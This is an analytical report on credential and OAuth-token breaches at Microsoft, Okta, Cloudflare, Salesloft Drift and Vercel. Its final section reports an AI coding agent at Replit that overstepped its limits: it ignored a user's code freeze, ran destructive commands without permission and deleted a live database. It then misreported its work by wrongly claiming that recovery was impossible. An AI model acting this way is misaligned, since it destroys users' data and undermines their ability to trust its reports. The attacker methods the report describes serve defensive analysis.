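In the emergency directive *ED 24-02* (2024), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) called the theft of agencies' correspondence "a grave and unacceptable risk". Agencies with exposed credentials had to reset them, check the logs for misuse and deactivate any associated applications they no longer needed. CISA has since closed the directive, according to HSToday's *CISA retires ten emergency directives*.

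### Would a second factor have solved the problem?

In its technical account, Microsoft said that if the same team set up the test tenant today, mandatory policy would ensure that it had a second login factor and the company's "active protections". A second factor would probably have prevented the initial break-in, because a password spray produces only a password.

But the remark is about a new tenant, and this one was old. Microsoft had a better standard by January 2024 but hadn't applied it everywhere. When it announced the intrusion, it promised to bring its old systems up to current standards immediately, even if this disrupted existing business processes. That suggests Microsoft had delayed partly for fear of disrupting them.

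Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, wrote on LinkedIn that calling the tenant "legacy" was "a dodge", because it had access to production systems until a few weeks earlier. He worked for SentinelOne, a competitor, so he had an interest in criticising Microsoft. But Microsoft's own account supports his main point, since the old test application had elevated access to the corporate environment.

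A second factor on the test account also wouldn't have reduced the application's permissions. Application identities "can't perform multifactor authentication", according to Microsoft's documentation, so anyone with one of the application's secrets could still have logged in as the application. A rogue employee allowed to add secrets could have passed the second factor legitimately and then created one.

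If the application had lacked its corporate permissions, the guessed password would have given the hackers access to a test tenant but no route through the application to company email. The excess permissions were therefore the more serious of the two weaknesses, although the missing second factor was probably easier to fix across many tenants. Microsoft's "active protections" may include checks on applications, but the company didn't describe them.

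Microsoft's Conditional Access can restrict an application's logins, but Entra Diff's *Day in brief* (2026), a summary of changes to Microsoft's documentation, reports that the control covers only applications registered in the same tenant and built for that tenant alone. If Robbins is right that the test application was registered in another tenant and used in the corporate one, Conditional Access wouldn't have covered it there.

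### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft's later security programme treats forgotten tenants and applications with too many permissions as separate problems. Its guidance to customers recommends using multi-factor authentication for tenants and retiring unused ones. It also recommends removing unused applications, tightening application permissions and requiring strong authorisation.

Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) reported that by May 2024 the company had enforced multi-factor authentication by default across more than a million of its own tenants, including test tenants. It had also removed 730,000 applications that were past their intended life or did not meet its standards. By April 2025 it had removed 6.3 million tenants in total, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025).

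Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports the removal of 1.4 million unused applications. That figure doesn't show how many of the remaining applications have more access than they need. A Microsoft tool for customers counts an application as unused if it hasn't received a token for more than 90 days, so it wouldn't identify an old test application that ran once a month, however much access that application had.

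Two other changes address the weakness that Robbins describes more directly. Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) announced a standard for how applications used in several tenants may get access, noting that attackers had "repeatedly targeted" these applications to move between systems. It also described controls that stop an application's credentials from working across tenant boundaries. By July 2026 Microsoft had isolated 98.7% of credentials in this way, but it did not give the total, so the remainder could be a handful or many thousands.

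## Four credentials Cloudflare did not replace after the Okta breach

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network that protects and speeds up websites. In October 2023, it knew that hackers had stolen a set of its credentials through a breach at Okta, whose software handles employee logins for more than 18,000 customers. Cloudflare meant to replace all the stolen credentials but left four working, and in November hackers used those four to get in.

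### How hackers got into Okta's support system

When a customer reports a problem, Okta's support staff often ask for a HAR file, a recording of the traffic between the customer's browser and a website. The file can include session tokens, which websites use to recognise a logged-in user. As with OAuth tokens, anyone who has a session token can usually use it. *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (Bradbury, 2023) advised customers to remove the tokens before sending the file.

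From 28 September to 17 October 2023, hackers had access to files associated with 134 Okta customers. They entered Okta's support system through a service account that could view and update support cases. They then used tokens from the files to hijack sessions at five of those customers.

Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, reported that an employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on an Okta laptop, and that the employee's Google account held the service account's username and password. Okta has not confirmed how the hackers got these credentials, but it thinks they most likely broke into that Google account or the employee's personal device.

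Dan Goodin, a journalist at Ars Technica, put more of the blame on Okta's own controls. In comments quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2023), he argued that Okta should have restricted the account to certain network addresses and changed its credentials regularly. He seems to be right, because a password that works from any computer is dangerous wherever someone saves it. The four fixes Okta listed that November included blocking personal Google profiles on company laptops, but not address limits for the support system's service accounts. Okta later let customers restrict API tokens to approved addresses.

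Two customers had warned Okta early, 1Password on 29 September and the security company BeyondTrust on 2 October. According to BeyondTrust (2023), the hackers tried to use a stolen token within 30 minutes after one of its administrators uploaded a HAR file. The administrator's account required a strong second factor, but the token came from a session that had already passed that check. A separate policy kept the hackers out of the administration console because they weren't on a company-managed device. They then used Okta's API to create an account called "svc_network_backup", imitating the names of BeyondTrust's service accounts. BeyondTrust disabled the account before they could use it.

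Okta took another two weeks to find the cause. Its support system logged one kind of event when someone opened a file from a support case and a different kind when someone went to the Files tab, as the hackers had. Investigators looked at the first kind until BeyondTrust gave them a suspicious IP address on 13 October. Three days later they traced it to the service account. Okta later found that the hackers had also taken contact details for nearly all its support users, according to Axios' *Okta says nearly all customers affected in October breach, not 1%* (2023).

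### The four credentials

Cloudflare noticed hackers in its Okta system on 18 October. *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) explains that the hackers had taken a session token from an employee's support ticket and compromised two employee accounts. Okta had cancelled the stolen tokens it knew about on 17 October, but its logs were missing the hackers' final hours of activity. On 19 October, Okta found more stolen files and identified Cloudflare as a target, so Cloudflare's token was probably in one of those files.

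Zaman and colleagues wrote that Cloudflare had contained the incident before the hackers could "establish persistence", meaning a lasting way back in. Their advice to other Okta customers focused on passwords, second factors, sessions and changes to user accounts, and didn't mention replacing service tokens. Cybersecurity Dive later pointed out that the intrusion had not been contained.

After the second intrusion, Cloudflare's chief executive, technology chief and security chief published a fuller account, *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas wrote that staff had failed to replace one service token and three service accounts "out of thousands" because they mistakenly believed the four credentials were unused. The post doesn't explain how the Okta breach exposed so many credentials.

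Three of the four credentials gave access to Atlassian software that Cloudflare ran on its own server: the issue tracker Jira, the wiki Confluence and the source code system Bitbucket.

| Credential | What it opened | What the hackers did with the access |
|---|---|---|
| Token for Moveworks, an automated help desk | Remote access to the Atlassian system | Got through Cloudflare's gateway |
| Service account for Smartsheet, a project-management service | Jira, with administrative rights | Read tickets and wiki pages, created a user account and installed remote-control software |
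| Bitbucket service account | Source code | Viewed 120 code repositories and copied 76 |
| Service account for an environment in Amazon's cloud | The systems behind the Cloudflare Apps marketplace | Entered the environment but found no route to customer data or the global network |

The hackers used the Moveworks token to get through the gateway, then the Smartsheet account to log in to the Atlassian software. Replacing either credential might have closed this route. The Smartsheet account also had administrative rights over Jira, which made the hackers' next steps possible. Cloudflare doesn't explain why the account had those rights.

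### Ten days in November

The hackers began testing the credentials on the morning of 14 November, nearly four weeks after Cloudflare discovered the first intrusion. They failed to log in to Cloudflare's Okta account or its dashboard, but they got into the Amazon environment. The next day they reached Jira and the wiki. They searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token", and read tickets about replacing secrets, bypassing multi-factor authentication and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach.

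On 16 November the attackers used the Smartsheet account to create an Atlassian account that looked like an ordinary employee's, and added it to several user groups. They would still be able to log in if Cloudflare removed the Smartsheet account. Unlike the fake account at BeyondTrust, which imitated a program, this one imitated a person, so a reviewer looking only for unfamiliar service accounts would have missed it.

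The hackers took a break, apparently checking once or twice that their access still worked, and returned on 22 November, the day before Thanksgiving. They used ScriptRunner, a Jira add-on, to install Sliver, a remote-control tool used by security testers and attackers. They could then control the Atlassian server without logging in through either account.

From there the hackers tried to reach a console server for Cloudflare's unopened data centre in São Paulo. Cloudflare acknowledges that it wasn't enforcing one of its access rules, but the attempt failed anyway. Over the next day the hackers viewed 120 of the company's 11,904 code repositories and copied 76 of them to the Atlassian server. Cloudflare couldn't confirm that the copies had left its network, but treated them as stolen.

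The hackers also opened only 36 of 2,059,357 Jira tickets and 202 of 194,100 wiki pages, but they had chosen what to read. Almost all the copied repositories dealt with how Cloudflare managed its network, backups, logins and remote access, which would be useful to someone planning a deeper intrusion. A few also contained encrypted secrets. An alert for unusually large amounts of reading, like the one GSA planned for its bots, might well have missed so little activity.

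### The alert on Thanksgiving Day

At 15:58 UTC on 23 November the hackers added the Smartsheet account to an administrator group. An automatic alert reached the security team two minutes later. Staff disabled the account at 16:35, then found and disabled the fake employee account at 17:23.

The hackers were still active at 10:44 the next morning, more than 17 hours after staff closed both accounts. They probably still had access through Sliver, which Cloudflare didn't remove until 11:59. As at Microsoft, closing the account the hackers started from wouldn't have been enough to keep them out.

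The alert came quickly after the hackers changed the Smartsheet account's permission groups. By then they had been using the account for eight days, with administrative rights over Jira, and Cloudflare reports no earlier alert. If they had left the groups alone, they might have stayed undetected for longer.

### Why the hackers got no further

Cloudflare says its access controls, firewall rules and hardware keys stopped the hackers from reaching other systems. Employees use the keys as a second factor, but the hackers got through the gateway with the Moveworks token, evidently without a key.

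The Amazon environment is the clearest evidence that separating systems helped. The hackers had a working credential and got in, but the environment had no connection to Cloudflare's global network and held no customer data. This protection didn't depend on anyone replacing the credential or noticing the login. Cloudflare also logged failed attempts to reach its systems for network configuration, building software and managing releases.

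Cloudflare sells the kind of access controls it credits with limiting the hackers, so it had an interest in praising them. But CrowdStrike, a security company it hired to investigate, found no hacker activity that Cloudflare had missed. That supports Cloudflare's account of how far the hackers got, although it doesn't show which control stopped each attempt.

Cloudflare and its partners in industry and government believed the hackers worked for a nation state and wanted lasting access to the global network. Cloudflare didn't name the country.

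### The cost of the response

On 27 November Cloudflare assigned a large part of its technical staff to a project called "Code Red", which lasted until 5 January. They replaced all of the more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems for signs of intrusion, and reinstalled the software on every machine in the global network. Cloudflare also sent the São Paulo equipment back to its manufacturers, and replaced it even though they found nothing wrong.

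Ranee Bray, the security team's chief of staff, said in an interview in *Teamwork for Internet security* (Tomé, Bray and colleagues, 2024) that finance, communications and human resources, as well as engineering, had to give Code Red requests priority.

Most of this was a precaution. Cloudflare already believed that the hackers' access had been limited, but the hackers had read a good deal about its network, and Cloudflare couldn't rule out having missed something in the logs. The work probably took staff time more than anything else. Board Cybersecurity's *Cloudflare, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2024) reproduces part of the annual report, where Cloudflare told investors that past security incidents hadn't materially affected the business. That passage doesn't name this incident.

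Some retellings wrongly put the large credential rotation before the intrusion. Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloudflare Hacked Following Okta Compromise*, for example, describes staff missing "4 out of more than 5,000 credentials". That figure comes from Code Red, after the hackers had gone. Cloudflare gives only "thousands" for October. The large rotation was one consequence of leaving four stolen credentials in place, but the reversed order makes it look like a precaution that narrowly failed.

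### How anyone could have tested "unused"

Cloudflare believed the four credentials were unused, which it later called "incorrect". It doesn't describe anyone checking login records before reaching that conclusion. If Smartsheet was still connecting to Jira in October, a search of Jira's logs for the Smartsheet account should have shown this.

Even if the credentials had really been unused, that would have been a poor reason to leave them working, because a thief can use a credential that the company no longer does. The Cloud Security Alliance article makes a similar point, and reports that on average 51% of an organisation's third-party integrations are inactive. Unused credentials are also the easiest to deal with, because staff can cancel them without arranging a replacement or breaking anything.

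Cancelling a credential that seems unused is risky because something may still depend on it. Jones describes an example in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*. Engineers were replacing the credentials that Cloudflare's R2 storage service used to reach its stored data. They mistakenly put the new ones into a development copy of the service, then deleted the old ones, which the live service still needed. For 67 minutes, customers couldn't save anything to R2, and about 35% of attempts to read data failed.

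In response to the outage, Cloudflare began logging the last characters of the ID of the credential R2 was using. Staff must now see the new credential's ID in the storage system's logs before they delete the old credential.

A similar record would have helped Cloudflare determine in October 2023 whether its own programs needed the four credentials. It couldn't have shown that they were safe to keep, because the hackers didn't start trying them until mid-November. After a supplier's breach in August 2025, Cloudflare replaced all 104 of the Cloudflare API tokens it found in the stolen data, although it had seen no suspicious activity involving them (Cloudflare, 2025).

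## Integration tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift and Context.ai

In August 2025 Cloudflare lost data to hackers again, this time through a credential held by its supplier Salesloft, a sales software company. Salesloft's product Drift puts an AI chat window on other companies' websites. Hackers took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other systems and used them to copy data from Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. In spring 2026, hackers used a token from Context.ai's AI office tool to get into Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies.

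### How one break-in opened hundreds of customers

Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors to its website contact it. For this, Drift needs access to a customer's Salesforce records, which it gets with an OAuth token. Each token opens only one customer's system, but Drift must store all of them in usable form because it has to use them at any hour with nobody present. A thief who gets into that store can reach the customers' Salesforce records without breaking into any of the customers' own systems.

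The service that issues a token can store it more safely. It only has to recognise the token when a program presents it, so it can keep a scrambled version that is useless for logging in. In April 2022, hackers stole tokens that GitHub users had granted to Heroku and Travis CI, two services that build and run software, and used them to download private code from dozens of organisations. GitHub's *Security alert* (2022) argued that the tokens hadn't been stolen from GitHub, because GitHub doesn't store them in usable form.

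For most of the affected users, the hackers listed the organisations the user belonged to, then looked through the private code of the ones that interested them and copied some of it. GitHub suspected that they were searching the code for secrets that would let them into other systems. That had already happened at npm, a GitHub business that distributes JavaScript packages. According to GitHub's *npm security update* (2022), the hackers used an Amazon cloud key from npm's private code to enter npm's systems and take a 2015 archive with the usernames, email addresses and scrambled passwords of about 100,000 people.

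Drift's tokens opened a wider range of systems. Drift offered connections to 58 outside tools, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. Salesloft first announced that the incident affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Google's investigators soon found that on 9 August the hackers had also used tokens for a feature called Drift Email to get into a very small number of Google email accounts (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). They advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

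Austin Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* includes Okta among the 700, although Okta kept the hackers out, so the figure isn't a count of confirmed thefts. By then, nearly 40 companies had publicly disclosed that the campaign had affected them, and more than 20 of those sold cybersecurity products.

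Having so many tokens in one place did make the response quicker. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens at once. Salesloft later replaced its own central keys, which made the other affected OAuth tokens useless too. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys instead. Salesloft couldn't cancel those keys, so each customer had to cancel them in each service.

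### From a GitHub account to the tokens

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's investigation firm, to find out how the hackers had reached the tokens. Its findings appear in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. (Salesloft has since merged with Clari, another sales software company.)

From March to June 2025 the hackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are automated jobs that GitHub runs. They also explored the systems behind Drift and the main Salesloft product. They then entered Drift's environment in Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens. According to Mandiant's final summary, the intrusion began on 22 March, more than four months before the first known theft from a customer on 8 August.

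According to the summary, the hackers also used Salesloft's personal access tokens to search for secrets, and took both secrets and code. A personal access token lets a program use GitHub in a developer's name. During the clean-up, Mandiant and Salesloft also replaced secrets they had found in the code. So the hackers may well have found a key to Drift's Amazon environment on GitHub, much as the 2022 hackers found one to npm's. Salesloft hasn't confirmed this or explained how the hackers got into its GitHub account.

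If that reconstruction is right, the hackers could have gone from the first GitHub token to the customers' data without a person's password. Salesloft has since blocked personal access tokens and outside collaborators from its GitHub account.

The hackers' identity is still unclear. Members of a Telegram group repeatedly claimed responsibility but offered no details to prove it. Larsen told Krebs on Security (2025) that no compelling evidence linked the theft to ShinyHunters, an extortion group, or to any other known group.

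### Why the thieves wanted support cases

Google's investigators concluded that the hackers mainly wanted more credentials. The hackers counted the records in each customer's Salesforce, exported them in bulk, and then searched the copies for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. A plain text search will find long-term Amazon keys, for example, because their identifiers start with AKIA.

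Support cases can contain secrets that attackers can use. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers for secrets, but a customer trying to fix a fault may paste in a log or a key. Okta's support files had exposed session tokens in a similar way two years earlier. The 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the stolen text came from Cloudflare's customers, who may never have used Drift or known that Cloudflare did. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025) quotes a Google Cloud spokesperson confirming that the stolen data contained victims' secrets.

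According to Cloudflare's timeline of its own case, the hackers tested a Cloudflare API token on 9 August with TruffleHog, an open-source tool that finds secrets and checks whether they work. The token was invalid. The hackers hadn't yet entered Cloudflare's Salesforce, so Cloudflare thinks the token may have come from another Drift customer. If it did, the hackers were already testing stolen secrets a day after their first known theft.

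The attackers got into Cloudflare's Salesforce late on 12 August and took some case data the next day. On 14 August they spent hours counting records, studying how the support team worked, and checking how many requests the system would accept. They came back on 17 August from a different address and exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare could reconstruct it from the remaining logs.

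An alert for unusually large exports could have detected this theft, unlike the 2023 intrusion, in which the hackers read very little. But the export might have finished before anyone looked at the alert. The hackers' network address was a better warning, because Drift's connections should come only from a known list of addresses and the hackers were using their own server. An alert for connections from unlisted addresses would have gone off 21 hours before they first took case data and more than four days before the bulk export.

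Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August. Salesloft had cut Drift's Salesforce connections and posted a public notice three days earlier, but Cloudflare had no indication then that its own data was affected. After learning of the theft, Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce system and reconnected them one by one, with new secrets that it replaces every week.

Cloudflare doesn't say which scopes Drift's token had, or why a chat tool could export the text of so many support cases. Cloudflare's sales staff also use these cases, which may explain the access. But a tool that passes on enquiries from a website probably doesn't need to read years of correspondence about customers' technical faults. Cloudflare's later advice to other companies included auditing what each outside application can do and not giving suppliers administrator accounts.

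### Why the stolen token failed at Okta

How much a customer lost depended largely on what it had connected to Drift and whether it had limited the connection.

| Company | Connection to Drift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Salesforce | Hackers exported the text of support cases, including 104 API tokens |
| Zscaler | Salesforce, with a token still active after it stopped using Drift | Hackers took business contacts, licensing details and text from some support cases |
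| Okta | Salesforce, with limits on network addresses | Hackers tried a stolen token and failed |
| Elastic | Drift Email | One email account exposed, Salesforce unaffected |
| Sophos | Drift without a Salesforce connection | No route to Salesforce through Drift |
| Secureworks | Removed in April 2025 | No connection left to misuse |

Okta's case is the most useful because the hackers tried a stolen token there. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that it had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses. The hackers connected from somewhere else, so Salesforce refused them. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that the attempts lasted only a short time. He suspected that a single script was trying all the stolen tokens and moved on when one failed.

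Okta sells identity software, so it benefits from describing its own security as a success, but its explanation fits the other evidence. Salesforce warned Zscaler that unauthorised IP addresses were using its Drift token, so the hackers' addresses stood out. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) also recommends restricting access by IP address.

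Okta's support system seems to have lacked this control when hackers broke into it in 2023. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) dates its stricter rules for critical software suppliers to late that year, soon after the breach. The rules require each supplier's product to be able to restrict the IP addresses from which programs, as well as people, can connect.

More of Drift's customers could have used this control, since Drift had published its addresses before the attack and Salesforce lets customers restrict connected applications to a list of addresses. But someone has to set up the list for each connection, test it and keep it current, or a supplier that adds a server will be locked out. Bradbury said this takes days or weeks and wanted vendors to reduce it to a few clicks. Okta also found that many online services don't offer address limits.

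Address limits would have been weaker against more patient hackers. Okta's rule allowed requests from Drift's own servers, and the hackers had been inside Drift's Amazon environment. If they could have sent their requests from there, the rule would have let them through. They may not have bothered, since the tokens worked from anywhere at many other companies.

Okta also recommends Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to the program that requested it. The program creates a pair of matching cryptographic keys and keeps one secret. It must sign each request with the secret key, and the receiving service refuses a token that arrives without the right signature. A thief who copies only the token can't use it, but DPoP adds little protection if the supplier stores the secret key beside the token, because a thief can copy both. Keeping the key in hardware that prevents copying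 would help, although a thief who controls the supplier's server could still use the key to sign requests.

Zscaler, another security company, had stopped using Drift in July for reasons unrelated to security, but it planned to keep the token active until the end of August. Its security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that the company wanted to make sure nothing still depended on the token. As a result, the token was still in Drift's store and still worked when the hackers arrived. In *Salesloft Drift Supply Chain Incident*, Curry (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had misused the stolen information.

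Zscaler might have avoided choosing between cancelling the token at once and waiting. Once it had stopped using Drift, any use of the token would have come from either a forgotten dependency or a thief, so an alert on any use would have been useful. It could also have suspended the token for a week to see whether anything broke.

Sophos and its subsidiary Secureworks fared better because they had fewer connections for hackers to exploit. Sophos' *Salesloft Drift security incident* (2025) explains that Secureworks had removed Drift and all its connections in April, while Sophos used the chat tool but had never linked it directly to Salesforce. Elastic, a search software company, found that its Salesforce system was unaffected but its Drift Email connection had exposed one email account.

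Curry also pointed out that Drift had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire, and probably hundreds of other companies'. A customer can use a questionnaire to ask whether a supplier protects its tokens, but still can't see how well the supplier protects them. The customer can, however, decide what a token gives access to, where it works and how long it lasts.

Few companies seem to have made those decisions before the next theft. From late October 2025, hackers did the same thing through Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships. Okta says more than 200 organisations had tokens exposed. Okta was again a customer, and again reported that its controls had protected it. Gainsight, too, had published its network addresses in advance.

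### An employee's "Allow All" at Vercel

Cloudflare and Zscaler had at least chosen Drift as a supplier. Vercel had never signed up with Context.ai.

In June 2025 Context.ai released its AI Office Suite, a consumer product whose AI agents helped people make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. The agents could also act in other applications the user connected. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that at least one Vercel employee appears to have signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. It adds that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad permissions in the company's Google Workspace, which holds its email and documents.

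Context.ai had a reason to emphasise Vercel's part in this. Vercel (2026) confirms in its security bulletin that an employee used the tool. It doesn't mention which permissions the employee granted, but it doesn't dispute Context.ai's account either.

Context.ai and Vercel agree on the outline of the attack. Hackers entered Context.ai's Amazon environment, probably took OAuth tokens belonging to some of its consumer users, and used one to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel adds that the hackers took over an employee's Google account, and from there reached the employee's Vercel account and then one of the company's internal environments. There they listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it runs and often include database passwords and API keys.

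Vercel hasn't explained how the Google account led to the Vercel account. The hackers might have used the Google account to sign in, or found another credential in the employee's email or documents. One employee's experiment with an office tool exposed the secrets of companies with no connection to Context.ai.

Vercel initially identified what it called a limited subset of customers. It later found a small number of additional accounts, but hasn't given a figure for either group. A few other customer accounts showed signs of compromise that Vercel believes were unrelated. Vercel and several partners also checked the software packages Vercel publishes for other developers and found no tampering. Vercel declared the incident closed on 16 October 2026.

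The informal sign-up made it harder for anyone to warn Vercel. Context.ai detected and stopped the intrusion into its Amazon environment in March, hired investigators and informed one customer it had identified as affected. It learned only in April, partly from information from Vercel, that hackers had probably taken consumers' tokens. Vercel had no contract with Context.ai, so it had no obvious reason to expect a warning about its Google accounts.

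Context.ai also closed the consumer product after the March intrusion. Shutting down its servers wouldn't by itself have cancelled the tokens, because Google had issued them. Any tokens that still worked after the shutdown were orphaned credentials. Context.ai says the theft happened before the shutdown, but it doesn't say when the tokens stopped working.

### How long the hackers had access

Some early accounts of the Vercel breach greatly overstated how long the hackers had access. The first version of Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), from 20 April, dated the compromise of Context.ai to around June 2024, marked that date as confirmed, and concluded that the attack had lasted about 22 months. Tokens from Context.ai's AI Office Suite can't have been stolen that early, because the company didn't release the product until June 2025.

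Trend Micro corrected the analysis the next day. It now says the attack lasted about two months, starting around February 2026, when password-stealing malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer. The February date comes from the security company Hudson Rock and from press reports. In its 19 April statement, Context.ai dated the intrusion into its Amazon environment to March but didn't mention malware. Vercel calls the event its April 2026 incident and doesn't say when the hackers first got in.

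Given the corrected dates, the breadth of the permissions probably mattered more than their age. The employee had granted the access at most about nine months before the theft and may still have been using the tool. A yearly review of connected applications could easily have missed it. If the attack had lasted 22 months, the case would have been mainly about a forgotten token.

The hackers may already have been using what they stole when Vercel announced the breach on 19 April. A Vercel customer reported that OpenAI had warned him on 10 April about a leaked API key, which he said had existed only in Vercel. Trend Micro notes that this is one person's account, and it doesn't show that Vercel knew about the breach at the time.

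### What the AI had to do with it

The hackers stole tokens from Drift, which Salesloft sold as an AI chat agent, and used them to run their own scripts against Salesforce. They did not need to talk to the chatbot or trick it, so the attack would have worked the same way if Drift had been an ordinary contact form with the same connection.

As far as either company has reported, Context.ai's agents also did nothing wrong, since nobody planted an instruction for them to follow and no agent went beyond its task. They mattered because they gave the employee a reason to connect the account. A program that makes slides from an uploaded file doesn't need access to a company's email, but an agent meant to work across someone's applications does need access, and the employee can't easily predict which parts it will use. That makes choosing "Allow All" understandable, but it is still dangerous.

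The 2026 breach involved a new kind of product but followed the same pattern as the breaches in 2022 and 2025. Each time, hackers stole working tokens from a supplier that held them for many users, then took or looked for credentials to other systems. AI agents will probably increase the number of such suppliers, because an agent needs access to accounts or data to be of much use in an office.

We can't tell from one employee's click whether people give AI tools broader access than they give other software, and Context.ai hasn't published how many of its users chose "Allow All". A handful of well-known breaches is also too few to show whether token thefts are becoming more common. No agent misbehaved in the Context.ai case, so it isn't evidence of how safely agents use their access.

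Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, suggested another role for AI. He wrote that he strongly suspected it had "significantly accelerated" the hackers, who moved fast and knew Vercel's systems well. He may be right, but ordinary scripts are fast too, and Vercel's bulletin describes the hackers' speed and knowledge without mentioning AI.

### Which variables stayed protected, and what Vercel changed

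Vercel let customers mark an environment variable as "sensitive", which meant that their programs could still use the value but nobody could read it back after saving it. The hackers read variables that were not marked sensitive. According to VPN Central's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets*, Vercel found no evidence that they had accessed any of the sensitive ones.

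The sensitive setting worked better than encryption alone because it stopped everyone, including Vercel's customers, from reading the values. The Stack reports Rauch saying that Vercel stores customer data "fully encrypted at rest", and Vercel's bulletin describes the hackers decrypting the variables they took. (Trend Micro's analysis contradicts itself on this point.) Encryption protects data if someone steals a disk, but it doesn't help much when the thief has the access of an authorised user, because the system decrypts values for that user.

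But the setting was off by default, so a password stayed readable unless a developer turned the setting on for it. Vercel couldn't rely on thousands of developers remembering to do that for every password.

Vercel soon reversed this. According to release notes for its command-line tool from around the time of the announcement, new variables are sensitive by default if they belong to a live site or a preview version. Developers could still opt out, and *Game Over For Trust*, a commentary on the breach by the research company Forrester, also notes that users can uncheck the new default. Development variables stayed readable because Vercel's system didn't support the sensitive setting for them.

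Vercel later replaced the setting, a checkbox that was easy to overlook, with a clearer choice. According to its *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*, developers now label each variable as "Config", which remains readable, or "Secret", which doesn't. However, Vercel also dropped a policy that let a team force every new variable to be sensitive, so a developer can still leave a password readable by labeling it Config.

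Teams can instead require the live site to use different secrets from preview and development, so that a thief who gets a development secret can't use it on the live site. *Build logs now redact Sensitive Environment Variable values* (Healey, 2026) explains that since July 2026, Vercel has also hidden sensitive values of 32 characters or more in the logs it keeps while building a customer's site. Shorter values can still appear there.

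These changes limit what the next intruder can read, but they don't replace credentials already stolen. Vercel warned customers that deleting a project, or even their whole account, wouldn't eliminate the risk. A stolen database password keeps working until someone changes it at the database.

The changes also address the end of the attack rather than its beginning. Forrester raises two separate questions about the beginning: whether the employee should have been able to change permissions at all, and whether anyone should have been able to grant "Allow All" to an AI tool the company hadn't approved. Vercel urged other companies' Google administrators to check whether anyone was using the Context.ai application, but it doesn't say in its bulletin whether it has since restricted which applications its own employees can connect.

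## Coding agents that deleted live systems

In the next cases, AI coding agents caused damage while working for their own users. No attacker was involved, unlike in the thefts from Drift and Context.ai. Coding agents write software and can also run commands on the systems that host it.

### A freeze that existed only in the conversation

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, an online service whose agent writes and runs software from a user's descriptions. About nine days in, the agent deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

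Lemkin had declared a freeze, a period in which nobody may change a live system. He repeated this eleven times in capital letters, but the agent kept changing code. After some of its database queries came back empty, it ran commands that destroyed the data.

Replit had no setting to enforce a freeze, so the freeze was only text in a conversation, which the model could read and still act against. The agent could reach live data because Replit used one database for both development and the live app, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised. An agent building an app has good reasons to create and delete tables, but these tables contained real records.

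When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent called it "a catastrophic failure on my part". Fortune (2025) reports that it also admitted running commands without permission and "panicking" at the empty results. These statements are weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain its actions produces a plausible explanation that may not match what led to them. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY, show that the rollback worked.

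Lemkin called this lying, and SaaStr's account accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion. But the same account also gives a more mundane explanation for the claim about the rollback, which is that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation. The Stack points out that this documentation described a rollback that reversed database changes across the "entire development environment". Because development and live data shared one database, the rollback probably covered the live data too, so the setup that exposed Lemkin's records to deletion may also have made them recoverable.

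Lemkin could easily have given up on them. He told Fortune that if he had known then what he learned later, he would have challenged what the agent told him instead of relying on it.

### What Replit changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. His staff began separating development databases from live ones that weekend. He also announced a planning mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making any. According to NDTV, he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. In August Replit (2025) gave the agent access to its documentation and redesigned the database screen so users could more easily tell the two databases apart.

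Access to the documentation makes the agent less likely to give false advice about recovery. The planning mode lets a user talk through ideas safely, but SaaStr noted that it wouldn't enforce a freeze once the agent resumed work. Separating the databases matters most because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and can view live data only through a read-only copy.

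The agent can still affect live data indirectly. When a user publishes an app, Replit copies the agent's structural changes, such as deleted columns, from the development database to the live database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, but a user who approves without reading could still lose a column.

Some older apps also kept sharing databases. Under Replit's earlier system, copying an app copied its database connection, so both apps and their published versions used the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

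### A token in an unrelated file

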